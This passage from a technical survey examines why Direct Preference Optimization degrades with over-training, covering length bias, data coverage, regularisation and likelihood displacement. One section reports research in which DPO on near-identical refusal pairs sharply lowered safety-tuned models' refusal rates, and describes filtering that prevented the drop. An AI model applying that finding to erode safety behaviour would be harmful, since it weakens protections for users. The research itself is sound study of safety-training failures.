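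The quadratic in d has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, so the win rates give little reason to think that DPO follows the reinforcement learning formula in particular. The formula also cannot hold at every distance, because it eventually falls below zero and a win rate cannot be negative.

"Scaling law" usually implies that a formula can predict results nobody has measured yet. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve passed such a test. Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves to policies they had already evaluated, and reported neither a comparable test nor a rule for how a and b change with model size. Their fits support the weaker claim that, within one setup, quality rises and then falls smoothly with d. A developer could not use them to predict where a new model would peak.

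### Longer answers

The best-documented symptom of long DPO training is that answers get longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. People had slightly favoured longer answers in both datasets. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, a difference of about 8%, while the averages for dialogue were 79.6 and 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data, and a smaller β led to longer answers.

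To find out where the extra length came from, Park and colleagues examined how the implicit reward varied with answer length. They found little or no relationship for answers in the dataset. For answers that the policies had written themselves, a linear fit on length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward. The researchers concluded that the length bias appears when the implicit reward has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

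Part of this correlation would arise even without such a bias. The log-ratio behind the implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token. When the policy writes the answer, the expected value of each term is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token probabilities, which is never negative. If the terms average 0.1 nats, a 40-token answer has a log-ratio of about 4 and an 80-token answer about 8, even if the policy has learned nothing about length. For answers from the dataset, the log-ratio has no built-in tendency to grow with length. The doubling of the answers' length is therefore better evidence of a length bias than the regression.

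Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression on the policies' own summaries for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features of the data, such as length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes some of the reliance on length to the loss, and proves that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

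Does growing length account for the decline in quality? Park and colleagues tested a version of DPO that discourages it. They subtracted a cost α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation, which gives the loss

−log σ(βh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. When the preferred answer is longer, the added term already explains part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.05 and a preferred answer 10 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5β to about 0.38β. If the preferred answer is 10 tokens shorter, the weight rises to about 0.62β.

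The length penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. At the same β, it made no statistically significant difference to the win rate on either dataset. Park and colleagues also compared penalised policies trained with a small β to plain DPO policies trained with β = 0.5 that wrote answers of similar length. The penalised policies had higher win rates, by nearly 20% on dialogue and nearly 15% on TL;DR. They had also moved further from the reference model, so drift involves more than changes in length.

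In a longer run on the dialogue data (two epochs at β = 0.1), plain DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of an epoch. By then its answers were almost twice as long as the reference model's, and afterwards only length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-penalised policy improved steadily through both epochs and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

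Later experiments suggest that length is not the whole explanation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The penalised policy did better after correction for length, but its win rate was lower than plain DPO's over part of the KL range. They concluded that the penalty changes the trade-off between KL and win rate but does not remove over-optimisation, and might even make it worse. Nguyen and colleagues tried the penalty on summaries with a much smaller β of 0.01, and the win rate again peaked early and then fell.

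These findings are compatible with the steady improvement in the dialogue run. In that run, the penalised policy had moved much less than the plain one by the end of the second epoch, so it may not have reached its peak. A plot against training time does not show whether a policy will never decline or is slowly approaching its peak.

The choice of judge also affects how useful the penalty appears. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data for one epoch, with and without the length penalty, and compared its answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. With a trained reward model as judge, the penalised policy had a win rate of 83.9%, slightly above the 81.8% for plain DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the penalised policy's win rate was only 58.0%, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. A bias towards longer answers in GPT-4 could explain this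 gap, but the penalty may also have removed useful content.

### Other tasks and larger models

Rafailov and colleagues checked their results in a single experiment with Gemma 2 and Anthropic's dialogue data, which changed both the model and the task at once. They tested only DPO and SLiC, at one model size, so the experiment provides no evidence for the more specific findings about IPO or scale.

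The summarisation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to a replication of the original experiment. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for two epochs and repeated the runs with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants they compared reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as KL divergence rose. A gold reward model both labelled the TL;DR training pairs and judged the results, so a mismatch between the labellers' preferences and the judge's cannot explain this decline, although it might explain the one in the original experiment.

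The best evidence for larger models comes from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), which used DPO as a baseline for a new method. Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr and Mistral (7 billion parameters each), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Yi (34 billion) on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring answer and one of the others. After every epoch, each model answered the 805 varied prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared these answers with those the model had given before DPO training. Barla and colleagues report that the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly for every model.

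The peak for plain DPO came at very different times in the four sets of experiments.

| Experiment | Policy | Preference data | β | Best win rate with plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | TL;DR, human labels | seven values | about 25% of an epoch, when β was small |
| Park and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Anthropic dialogue, human labels | 0.1 | within 10% of an epoch |
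| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | TL;DR, reward-model labels | 0.01 | after 30% to 40% of the data |
| Barla and colleagues | four models, 7 to 34 billion | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 0.1 | after a few epochs |

The experiments differ in too many ways besides model size for the last row to establish that larger models tolerate much more DPO training. Barla and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, equivalent here to 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's parameters. This restricts how the policy can change, and may have slowed the decline. Their prompts were also more varied than Reddit posts, and they measured win rates only once per epoch, so their curves would not show a rise and fall within an epoch.

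A decline in quality after several epochs is harder to interpret than one within the first, because the policy has by then trained on every pair several times and ordinary overfitting may contribute. Barla and colleagues' results show that DPO can reduce the quality of larger models' answers if training continues long enough, but they don't show how much of the decline would occur without repeating the data.

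Nguyen and colleagues were proposing alternatives to DPO, as were Barla and colleagues, so neither group had much reason to search for the settings at which plain DPO degrades least. Barla and colleagues used one value of β and one random seed throughout. A larger β or a lower learning rate might well have delayed or reduced the decline.

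## Why does quality fall when there is no separate reward model to exploit?

In RLHF, the policy samples an answer, the reward model sometimes scores it too highly, and reinforcement learning then makes similar answers more likely. DPO has no such loop, because training never samples answers or scores them with a reward model. An explanation for DPO has to show how poor answers become more likely when the loss involves only the answers in the dataset. One proposed mechanism is that the data leave the probabilities of most answers undetermined. Another is that the loss properly pulls the policy towards the reference model only while the two are close. More recent theory adds that a real network cannot represent every policy that the derivation of DPO assumes it can.

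### The data do not determine the policy

Rafailov and colleagues make the first mechanism visible by rewriting the loss with vectors. Let v be a vector with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and answer, equal to log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). For each preference pair i, let q_i be a query vector of the same length, with +1 in the position of the preferred answer, −1 in the position of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product q_i·v subtracts one entry of v from another and gives the margin of that pair, so the total loss is

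Σ_i g(β q_i·v)

For DPO, this is a logistic regression whose data matrix, Q, has the query vectors as its rows. In the summarisation experiments, Q has about 92,000 rows and a column for every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token summaries of each post.

A matrix with so many more columns than rows has a large null space, the set of vectors u with Qu = 0. Adding such a vector to v leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Some of these vectors change only the entries for answers absent from the dataset, whose columns are all zeros. Others lower the entries for all the dataset's answers to one prompt by the same amount, which cancels in the subtraction. A policy can therefore make all its training answers to a prompt less likely and give the freed probability to any unseen texts without changing the loss. The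 two cases in the worked example on DPO, IPO and SLiC differed by such a common shift, of −7 nats.

Rafailov and colleagues state the result as a proposition, adapted from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues. It has two conditions:

- The null space of Q contains a non-zero vector that involves only answers in the dataset.
- For every prompt, at least one possible answer is missing from the dataset.

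The loss then has infinitely many minima that place probability on answers missing from the dataset. The proof starts from any minimum and adds a null-space vector that lowers the probability of at least one answer in the dataset. It then adjusts the probabilities of the missing answers until the total is one again. Neither step changes a margin, so the result is also a minimum.

They describe the first condition as the harder one and use contradictory labels to satisfy it, but in DPO the common shift always satisfies it because both answers in every pair respond to the same prompt. Contradictory labels are useful because, when every label on a pair favours the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum for the proposition to describe.

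Their example has one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and that the dataset contains two labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and one preferring y₂ to y₁. The reference probabilities cancel, so h = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), and the DPO loss is

−log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh)

The loss is smallest at h = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, about 1.386. Every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal, nonzero probability reaches this value, whatever β is. Examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) for any small positive ε. As ε shrinks, the second policy almost always gives y₃, an answer that appears in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimum, but h is undefined there, so it is strictly a limit.

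The reference model's policy, which gives each answer a probability of one third, is also a minimum. DPO starts there and the gradients from the two labels cancel, so the policy never changes. The proposition therefore shows which policies minimise the loss, but not which of them training will reach.

A reward model trained on the same two labels should score y₁ and y₂ equally, but the labels don't determine its score for y₃ either. If it happens to score y₃ higher by 0.3, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives y₃ 91% of the time, and that policy is also one of DPO's minima. In RLHF, the reward model's generalisation sets the score of y₃, and a KL penalty measured on the policy's own answers limits how far the policy follows that score, whereas in DPO the policy's generalisation sets the probability of y₃ directly and no later stage applies a penalty.

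Collecting more labels on the same answers doesn't help. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a version of the result for unlimited data. A policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if we scale the probabilities of all the answers that can appear in the data for a prompt by a common factor and divide the remaining probability among the other answers in any way. Only data that include other answers can rule out the new policy, which is why theorists state guarantees against over-optimisation in terms of coverage, as Barla and colleagues note.

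### A small experiment where every sequence is visible

To test whether training moves probability to unseen answers, Rafailov and colleagues built a problem small enough to track every sequence. The policy makes three choices in a row, which stand in for the tokens of an answer. Each choice has three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. They fine-tuned it on three of the sequences, then trained it on a single preference for one of these over another. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

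All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, and it tended to concentrate on a few of them. Both sequences in the pair, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability. The trend was similar at every β, though the DPO runs were noisy. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence seemed to keep much of its probability. The researchers repeated that run three times and again saw noisy results. They take the variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

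The IPO loss can reach zero without moving probability out of the preference pair. At β = 0.5, it does so at a margin of 2. If fine-tuning had left one third of the probability on each of the three sequences, the policy could reach this margin by giving the preferred sequence 0.59 and the rejected one 0.08, without changing any other probability. The network trained with IPO still moved probability out of the pair, so DPO's incentive to keep increasing the margin cannot be the whole cause of this shift.

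The tree experiment has no measure of quality, however. It shows that probability moves to sequences the data don't cover, but it can't show that those sequences are worse than the others. The experiment also uses a single training pair, which is a deliberately extreme shortage of data.

### How far does the result carry over to a language model?

In the proof, each answer's probability can change independently of the others, as long as they all sum to 1. A policy that worked this way would have a separate logit for each answer (logits are the raw numbers that a softmax function converts into probabilities). Each step of gradient descent on one preference pair would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. If three answers start out equally likely, raising one logit by 1 and lowering another by 1 gives probabilities of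 0.67 for the preferred answer, 0.09 for the rejected one and 0.24 for the unseen one. The preferred answer's probability always rises under these updates, and in this example the unseen answer's probability falls.

Such a policy would not drift towards the bad minima, even though the loss permits them. The drift in the tree experiment therefore probably occurs because sequences share parameters, so training on one sequence also changes the probabilities of others.

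Kim and colleagues observed this sharing in a language model. Their theory, which treats answers as unconnected, predicts that one step of gradient descent does not change the probability of an answer absent from the data. When they took one step on a single preference pair, the preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. But an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many preferred answers fell, which they attribute partly to similar answers raising and lowering each other's probabilities.

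Sharing parameters doesn't remove the freedom the null-space argument describes. The smallest Pythia model in the summarisation experiments has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the dataset has preference pairs, so many parameter settings could fit the margins equally well. The way the network generalises determines which one training reaches.

The benefits of DPO come from the same generalisation. Researchers measure win rates on posts the policy has not trained on, and the loss contains no term for any answer to those posts. If the probabilities were all independent, DPO would leave the summaries of new posts unchanged. Quality rises at first because what the network learns from the pairs carries over well to other answers. The null-space argument explains why the loss doesn't stop this generalisation from going wrong later, but it doesn't predict when that will happen or which answers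 will gain probability.

A second argument from Rafailov and colleagues says more about the role of β. It treats the writing of each token as a decision. On this view, β times the policy's logit for a token acts as an estimate of the token's value, Q, which includes the value of whatever the policy can write next. The value of a partly written answer is then

V = β log Σ exp(Q/β)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. Suppose that 100 possible next tokens all have a true value of 0, and the policy overrates one of them by 1. The error raises V by only 0.02 if β = 1, but by 0.54 if β = 0.1. As β shrinks, V approaches the value of the single highest-rated token, so one mistake about an unseen continuation makes the text leading up to it look better too. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning know this problem well, and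 call it bootstrapping from out-of-distribution actions.

The argument fits the finding that quality falls more when β is small. But a small β also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model, which would produce the same pattern, and the paper has no experiment that separates the two explanations.

### The pull towards the reference model is only local

Because the DPO loss has no KL term, whatever holds the policy near the reference model has to come from the shape of the loss. Training starts at h = 0, so Nguyen and colleagues, following Tang and colleagues, expand the loss around that point:

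g(βh) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)βh + ½g″(0)β²h²

For DPO, the second-order expansion of the loss around a margin h of zero is 0.693 − βh/2 + β²h²/8. The middle term favours larger margins, while the last term penalises margins of either sign and so acts as regularisation. The approximation is close when the margin is small. At βh = 1 it gives 0.318, and the true loss is 0.313. At βh = 3 it still gives 0.318, but the true loss is 0.049. The approximate loss rises beyond βh = 2, whereas the true loss keeps falling, so the penalty suggested by the expansion does not stop margins from growing large.

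The squared term also depends on where the answers come from. Write s(y) for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so that h = s(y_w) − s(y_l). Swapping the two answers changes the sign of h but not h², so the labels don't affect this term. If both answers are independent draws from some distribution μ, the average gradient of ½h² is

2 E_μ[s ∇log π] − 2 E_μ[s] E_μ[∇log π]

where E_μ is the average over μ, and the gradient treats the sampled answers as fixed. When μ is the current policy, E_μ[∇log π] is zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. What remains is twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Tang and colleagues established this connection. It means that online training, which samples answers from the current policy, gets the effect of the KL penalty from the squared term, at least while margins are small.

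On fixed answers drawn from the reference model, the second part no longer vanishes. The average of s over the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the gradient contains the extra term

2 KL(π_ref ‖ π) · E_ref[∇log π]

Training moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. Its influence grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that once the policy has drifted, the squared term, which should keep it close to the reference model, raises the probability of answers that the reference model seldom gives.

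Averaged over independent draws from the data, ½h² is the variance of the log-ratio s. It is zero whenever all the answers have the same log-ratio, even −7, so the squared term pulls the log-ratios towards one another rather than towards zero. If the data covered every possible answer, equal log-ratios would have to be zero, because each model's probabilities add up to one. When the data have gaps, equal log-ratios need not be zero, and a shift common to all the log-ratios in the data changes neither the penalty nor the rest of the loss. The two mechanisms are therefore closely related, although the second can appear even when the data have no gaps.

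Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this with four possible actions. The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. For values of β from 0.05 to 1, they trained a policy towards the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. They then compared the gradient of the KL divergence with that of the squared term on reference data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was high for large β, fell quickly as β shrank, and could become negative. If the policy has one logit per action and sits exactly at the optimum, the calculation gives these values:

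| β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best action | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.9998 |
| Cosine similarity of the gradients | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

At β = 0.05, the probability of the first action has fallen from 50% to 0.02%, a log-ratio of −7.7. The two actions with no reward have log-ratios of −17.7, and the average log-ratio under the reference model is −10.7. Because the first action's log-ratio is above this average, the squared term pushes its probability down further, whereas a KL penalty would raise it again.

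The local pull does not by itself make DPO's final policy worse. Tang and colleagues prove that the global minimum of any loss in the convex family is the best KL-regularised policy for a reward that minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. With accurate preferences, complete coverage and an unrestricted policy, DPO would still reach the best policy in the four-action example. The pull does harm only when one of those conditions fails, and in practice they all do.

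SLiC raises a further doubt about how much the squared term matters. Its loss is linear until βh = 1, so g″(0) = 0 and it has no squared term near the start. If that term were an important restraint in DPO, SLiC should have declined sooner, yet the two behaved much alike in the summarisation experiment. More direct support comes from Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, which reweights the fixed data to imitate samples from the current policy and prevented the decline at β = 0.01. But the weights tended to shrink during training, and the researchers compare the effect to early stopping, so the improvement might not come from better regularisation.

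Because of the middle term of the expansion, DPO and IPO can nearly always reduce their loss by moving away from h = 0, even if the reference model is already ideal, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They prove that if a loss of this kind improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is ideal. They trace this to regularisation that applies equally to both kinds of prompt.

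How damaging this is depends on what "ideal" means. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the DPO optimum gives A more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who wants the policy to reflect the range of human preferences would call that a decline, but a judge comparing single answers would record a higher win rate. The RLHF objective has the same optimum here if its reward model is accurate. The theorem therefore helps explain why policies keep drifting, but not why judges come to like their answers less.

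### When the policy cannot express the right reward

The derivation of DPO assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to any answers. A network with a finite number of parameters can't do this, so it can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the expressible reward that minimises the total KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A poor fit on a rare pair adds little to this total, even if that pair contains the best answer.

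In one example, a policy chooses among three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

Suppose most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People tend to prefer the first, whose reward is higher by 1, and the policy matches this difference when βθ = 1. But that value also implies that the first answer's reward is 2 higher than the second's, when it should be 1 lower. With β = 10, the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.968. With β = 1, it falls to 1.845.

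Whether DPO fails here depends on how often each pair of answers is compared. If the three pairs are equally common, DPO lowers θ and the average reward rises. If the comparison between the first and third answers is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others, DPO moves θ the wrong way. Noise and missing answers can't explain this failure, because the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, their number is unlimited, and all three answers appear in the data. RLHF with the true reward would lower θ in either case, because it averages the reward over the policy's own answers, regardless of how often each pair appears in the data. A learned reward model could have errors of its own.

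Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis relies on a linear approximation that holds when β is large and the policy stays near the reference model, but over-optimisation is worst when β is small. The three-answer example doesn't need the approximation, because its reward differences are exactly proportional to θ. However, it has only one parameter, and its reward falls from the first step. For the reward to rise and then fall, the policy would have to be richer, so that early updates could help most answers and later ones could fit the common comparisons at the expense of the rest. This is plausible, but they don't derive it from the theory. They also propose AuxDPO, a modified loss with extra variables that absorb some of the mismatch, and report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. This result suggests that misspecification matters in real models, but doesn't link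 it to the decline over time.

Misspecification would help explain why the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model declined so much earlier than the larger ones, since a larger network can usually come closer to the true reward. The low-rank adaptation that Barla and colleagues used should make the problem worse, yet their models improved for several epochs. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

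Limits on training also restrict the policy. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima once any constraint applies, even if RLHF uses the true reward. These constraints include limited model capacity, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and early stopping. They tested this with three answers, adding the same penalty to both objectives. Without the penalty, the two methods reached almost the same policy, and the gap between them grew considerably as the penalty increased.

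When each pair has a single label and DPO is trained to its limit, the reference model no longer constrains the policy. Stopping early keeps the policy close to the reference model, but early stopping is itself a constraint, so the proof that DPO finds the RLHF optimum no longer applies to the policy that developers use.

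## Do falling probabilities or training metrics show when to stop?

DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred answers along with that of the rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin between the two. The fall can be seen in the training log before anyone samples and judges answers, so it would be a convenient warning if it marked when quality begins to drop. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces serious failures to the falling probabilities, while Rafailov and colleagues regard some of the fall as a normal part of learning.

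Razin and colleagues named this fall "likelihood displacement". It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset is lower after training than before, even though the loss has gone down. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must gain the probability that the preferred ones lose. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

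### Which pairs lower the preferred answer

Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the supervised stage, or interference between many training examples. Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers and showed that displacement doesn't need a large dataset or long answers. They used prompts that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token over ten prompts, before training and at its lowest point.

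| Model | Preferred / rejected | Before | Lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | mainly variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens that meant the opposite.

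This happens because of how the network's output layer works. A language model computes a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step on the pair "No" and "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The components that the two vectors share cancel out, and any token whose vector points in the remaining direction gets a higher score.

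Suppose the token vectors are No = (−1, 0.5), Never = (−1.5, 0) and Yes = (1, 0.5), where the first coordinate represents agreement. The difference between No and Never is (0.5, 0.5). Adding it to the hidden state once raises the score of Yes by 0.75 and lowers the score of No by 0.25 and of Never by 0.75. If No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, adding the difference three times changes them to 0.30, less than 0.01 and 0.70. The loss has fallen because the margin between No and Never has grown by 1.5 nats, but the model now usually answers Yes. This example holds the token vectors fixed, whereas training a real network also changes them.

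For whole answers, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out the effect of one small gradient step on a single pair. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers with respect to the model's parameters. Up to a common positive factor, the two log-probabilities change by

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

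rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The preferred answer becomes less likely when the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently longer. For example, if the preferred answer's gradient has length 2, the rejected answer's has length 3, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.8 and the rejected answer's falls by 4.2, so the margin grows by 3.4. If the similarity is 0.5 instead, the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 1.

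The margin always changes by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. A similar guarantee that Jian and colleagues state for the probabilities themselves does not hold in general. In the first case, if the preferred answer has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.01, the preferred answer loses about six times as much probability as the rejected one.

Razin and colleagues derived a score that needs no gradients, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

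CHES = S_w·S_l − ‖S_w‖²

S_w and S_l are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected answers. The formula matches the expression for the preferred answer above, except that hidden states replace gradients and the sign is reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in that answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset.

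To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Edit distance, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had suggested as an indicator, did not predict the falls.

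The score also depends on answer length, because nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a 10-token preferred answer paired with a 15-token rejected one would score 10 × 15 − 10² = 50, and swapping the labels would give 15 × 10 − 15² = −75. Preferred answers should therefore tend to lose probability when they are shorter than the rejected ones and gain it when they are longer. This may be part of why answers grow longer during DPO training, though Razin and colleagues did not test that.

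### A model trained to refuse that refused less

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Gemma-2B-IT and two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. Both models already refused most unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred over other answers. If both answers or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

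Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never". The refusal rate also fell when training used only the pairs with two refusals, and when it used only the pairs with two non-refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less than with filtering. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from varied models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals, which supports the view that similarity between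 the answers caused both.

The experiment shows that training on pairs of two refusals can do a good deal of damage, even though these pairs contain no preference between refusing and complying. It compares models only before and after training, so it does not show whether displacement explains why answers first improve and then decline. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

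### Does DPO mainly suppress rejected answers?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *3D-Properties*, based on how displacement develops during training. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the gradient for the rejected answer is π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) times as large as the gradient for the preferred answer. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the rejected answer's gradient is 100 times as large. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit (for β below 1), while the preferred answer's gradient vanishes.

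Yan and colleagues describe three effects, the three Ds of their paper's title: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected answers, degradation of training into only suppressing those answers, and dispersion of probability to unseen answers. They reproduced all three with a small network that chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. The preferred answers gained probability at first, while the rejected answers lost it. Later the preferred answers lost probability too, and two answers that appeared in no pair gained it.

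The gradient argument is weaker than it seems. Adding 0.001 to a probability of 0.001 doubles it, while adding 0.001 to 0.1 raises it by only 1%, so any loss based on the ratio of two probabilities is more sensitive to the smaller one. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward-model training, where the gradients with respect to the two scores are balanced, but DPO's gradients with respect to its own scores, the implicit rewards, are balanced in the same way.

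An asymmetry does arise inside the network, because the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be larger when the token is less likely. As training suppresses the rejected answer, its gradient g_l can therefore become large enough to make the preferred answer's probability fall instead of rise. Jian and colleagues observed this in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The preferred answers slowly gained probability and then lost it, and ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, where g_w is the preferred answer's gradient, went from positive to negative.

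In larger models, the evidence that a fast drop in the probability of rejected answers does harm is mixed. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 mark their solutions. The 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before training, 37.1% after DPO on pairs of its own answers, and 26.8% after DPO on pairs from other sources. The rejected answers lost probability most slowly with the model's own pairs, as the theory would suggest. The 33-billion-parameter model improved with both kinds of pair, from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own and 46.6% with the others. The two kinds of pair also differ in other ways, so the 13-billion result cannot isolate the effect of how fast the rejected answers lose probability.

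### Is the fall itself a problem?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that developers should expect preferred answers to lose some probability. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before starting DPO. If this works well, those answers look like samples from the reference model, and the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over them is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π). The divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) is called the forward KL, and it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. It is zero when DPO starts and positive whenever the policy differs from the reference model, so any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers.

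The average log-probability of answers drawn from the reference model can fall even when the policy improves. Suppose the reference model gives a good, a fair and a poor answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The good answer has gained probability from the other two, but the average has fallen by 0.09 nats. This counts as displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

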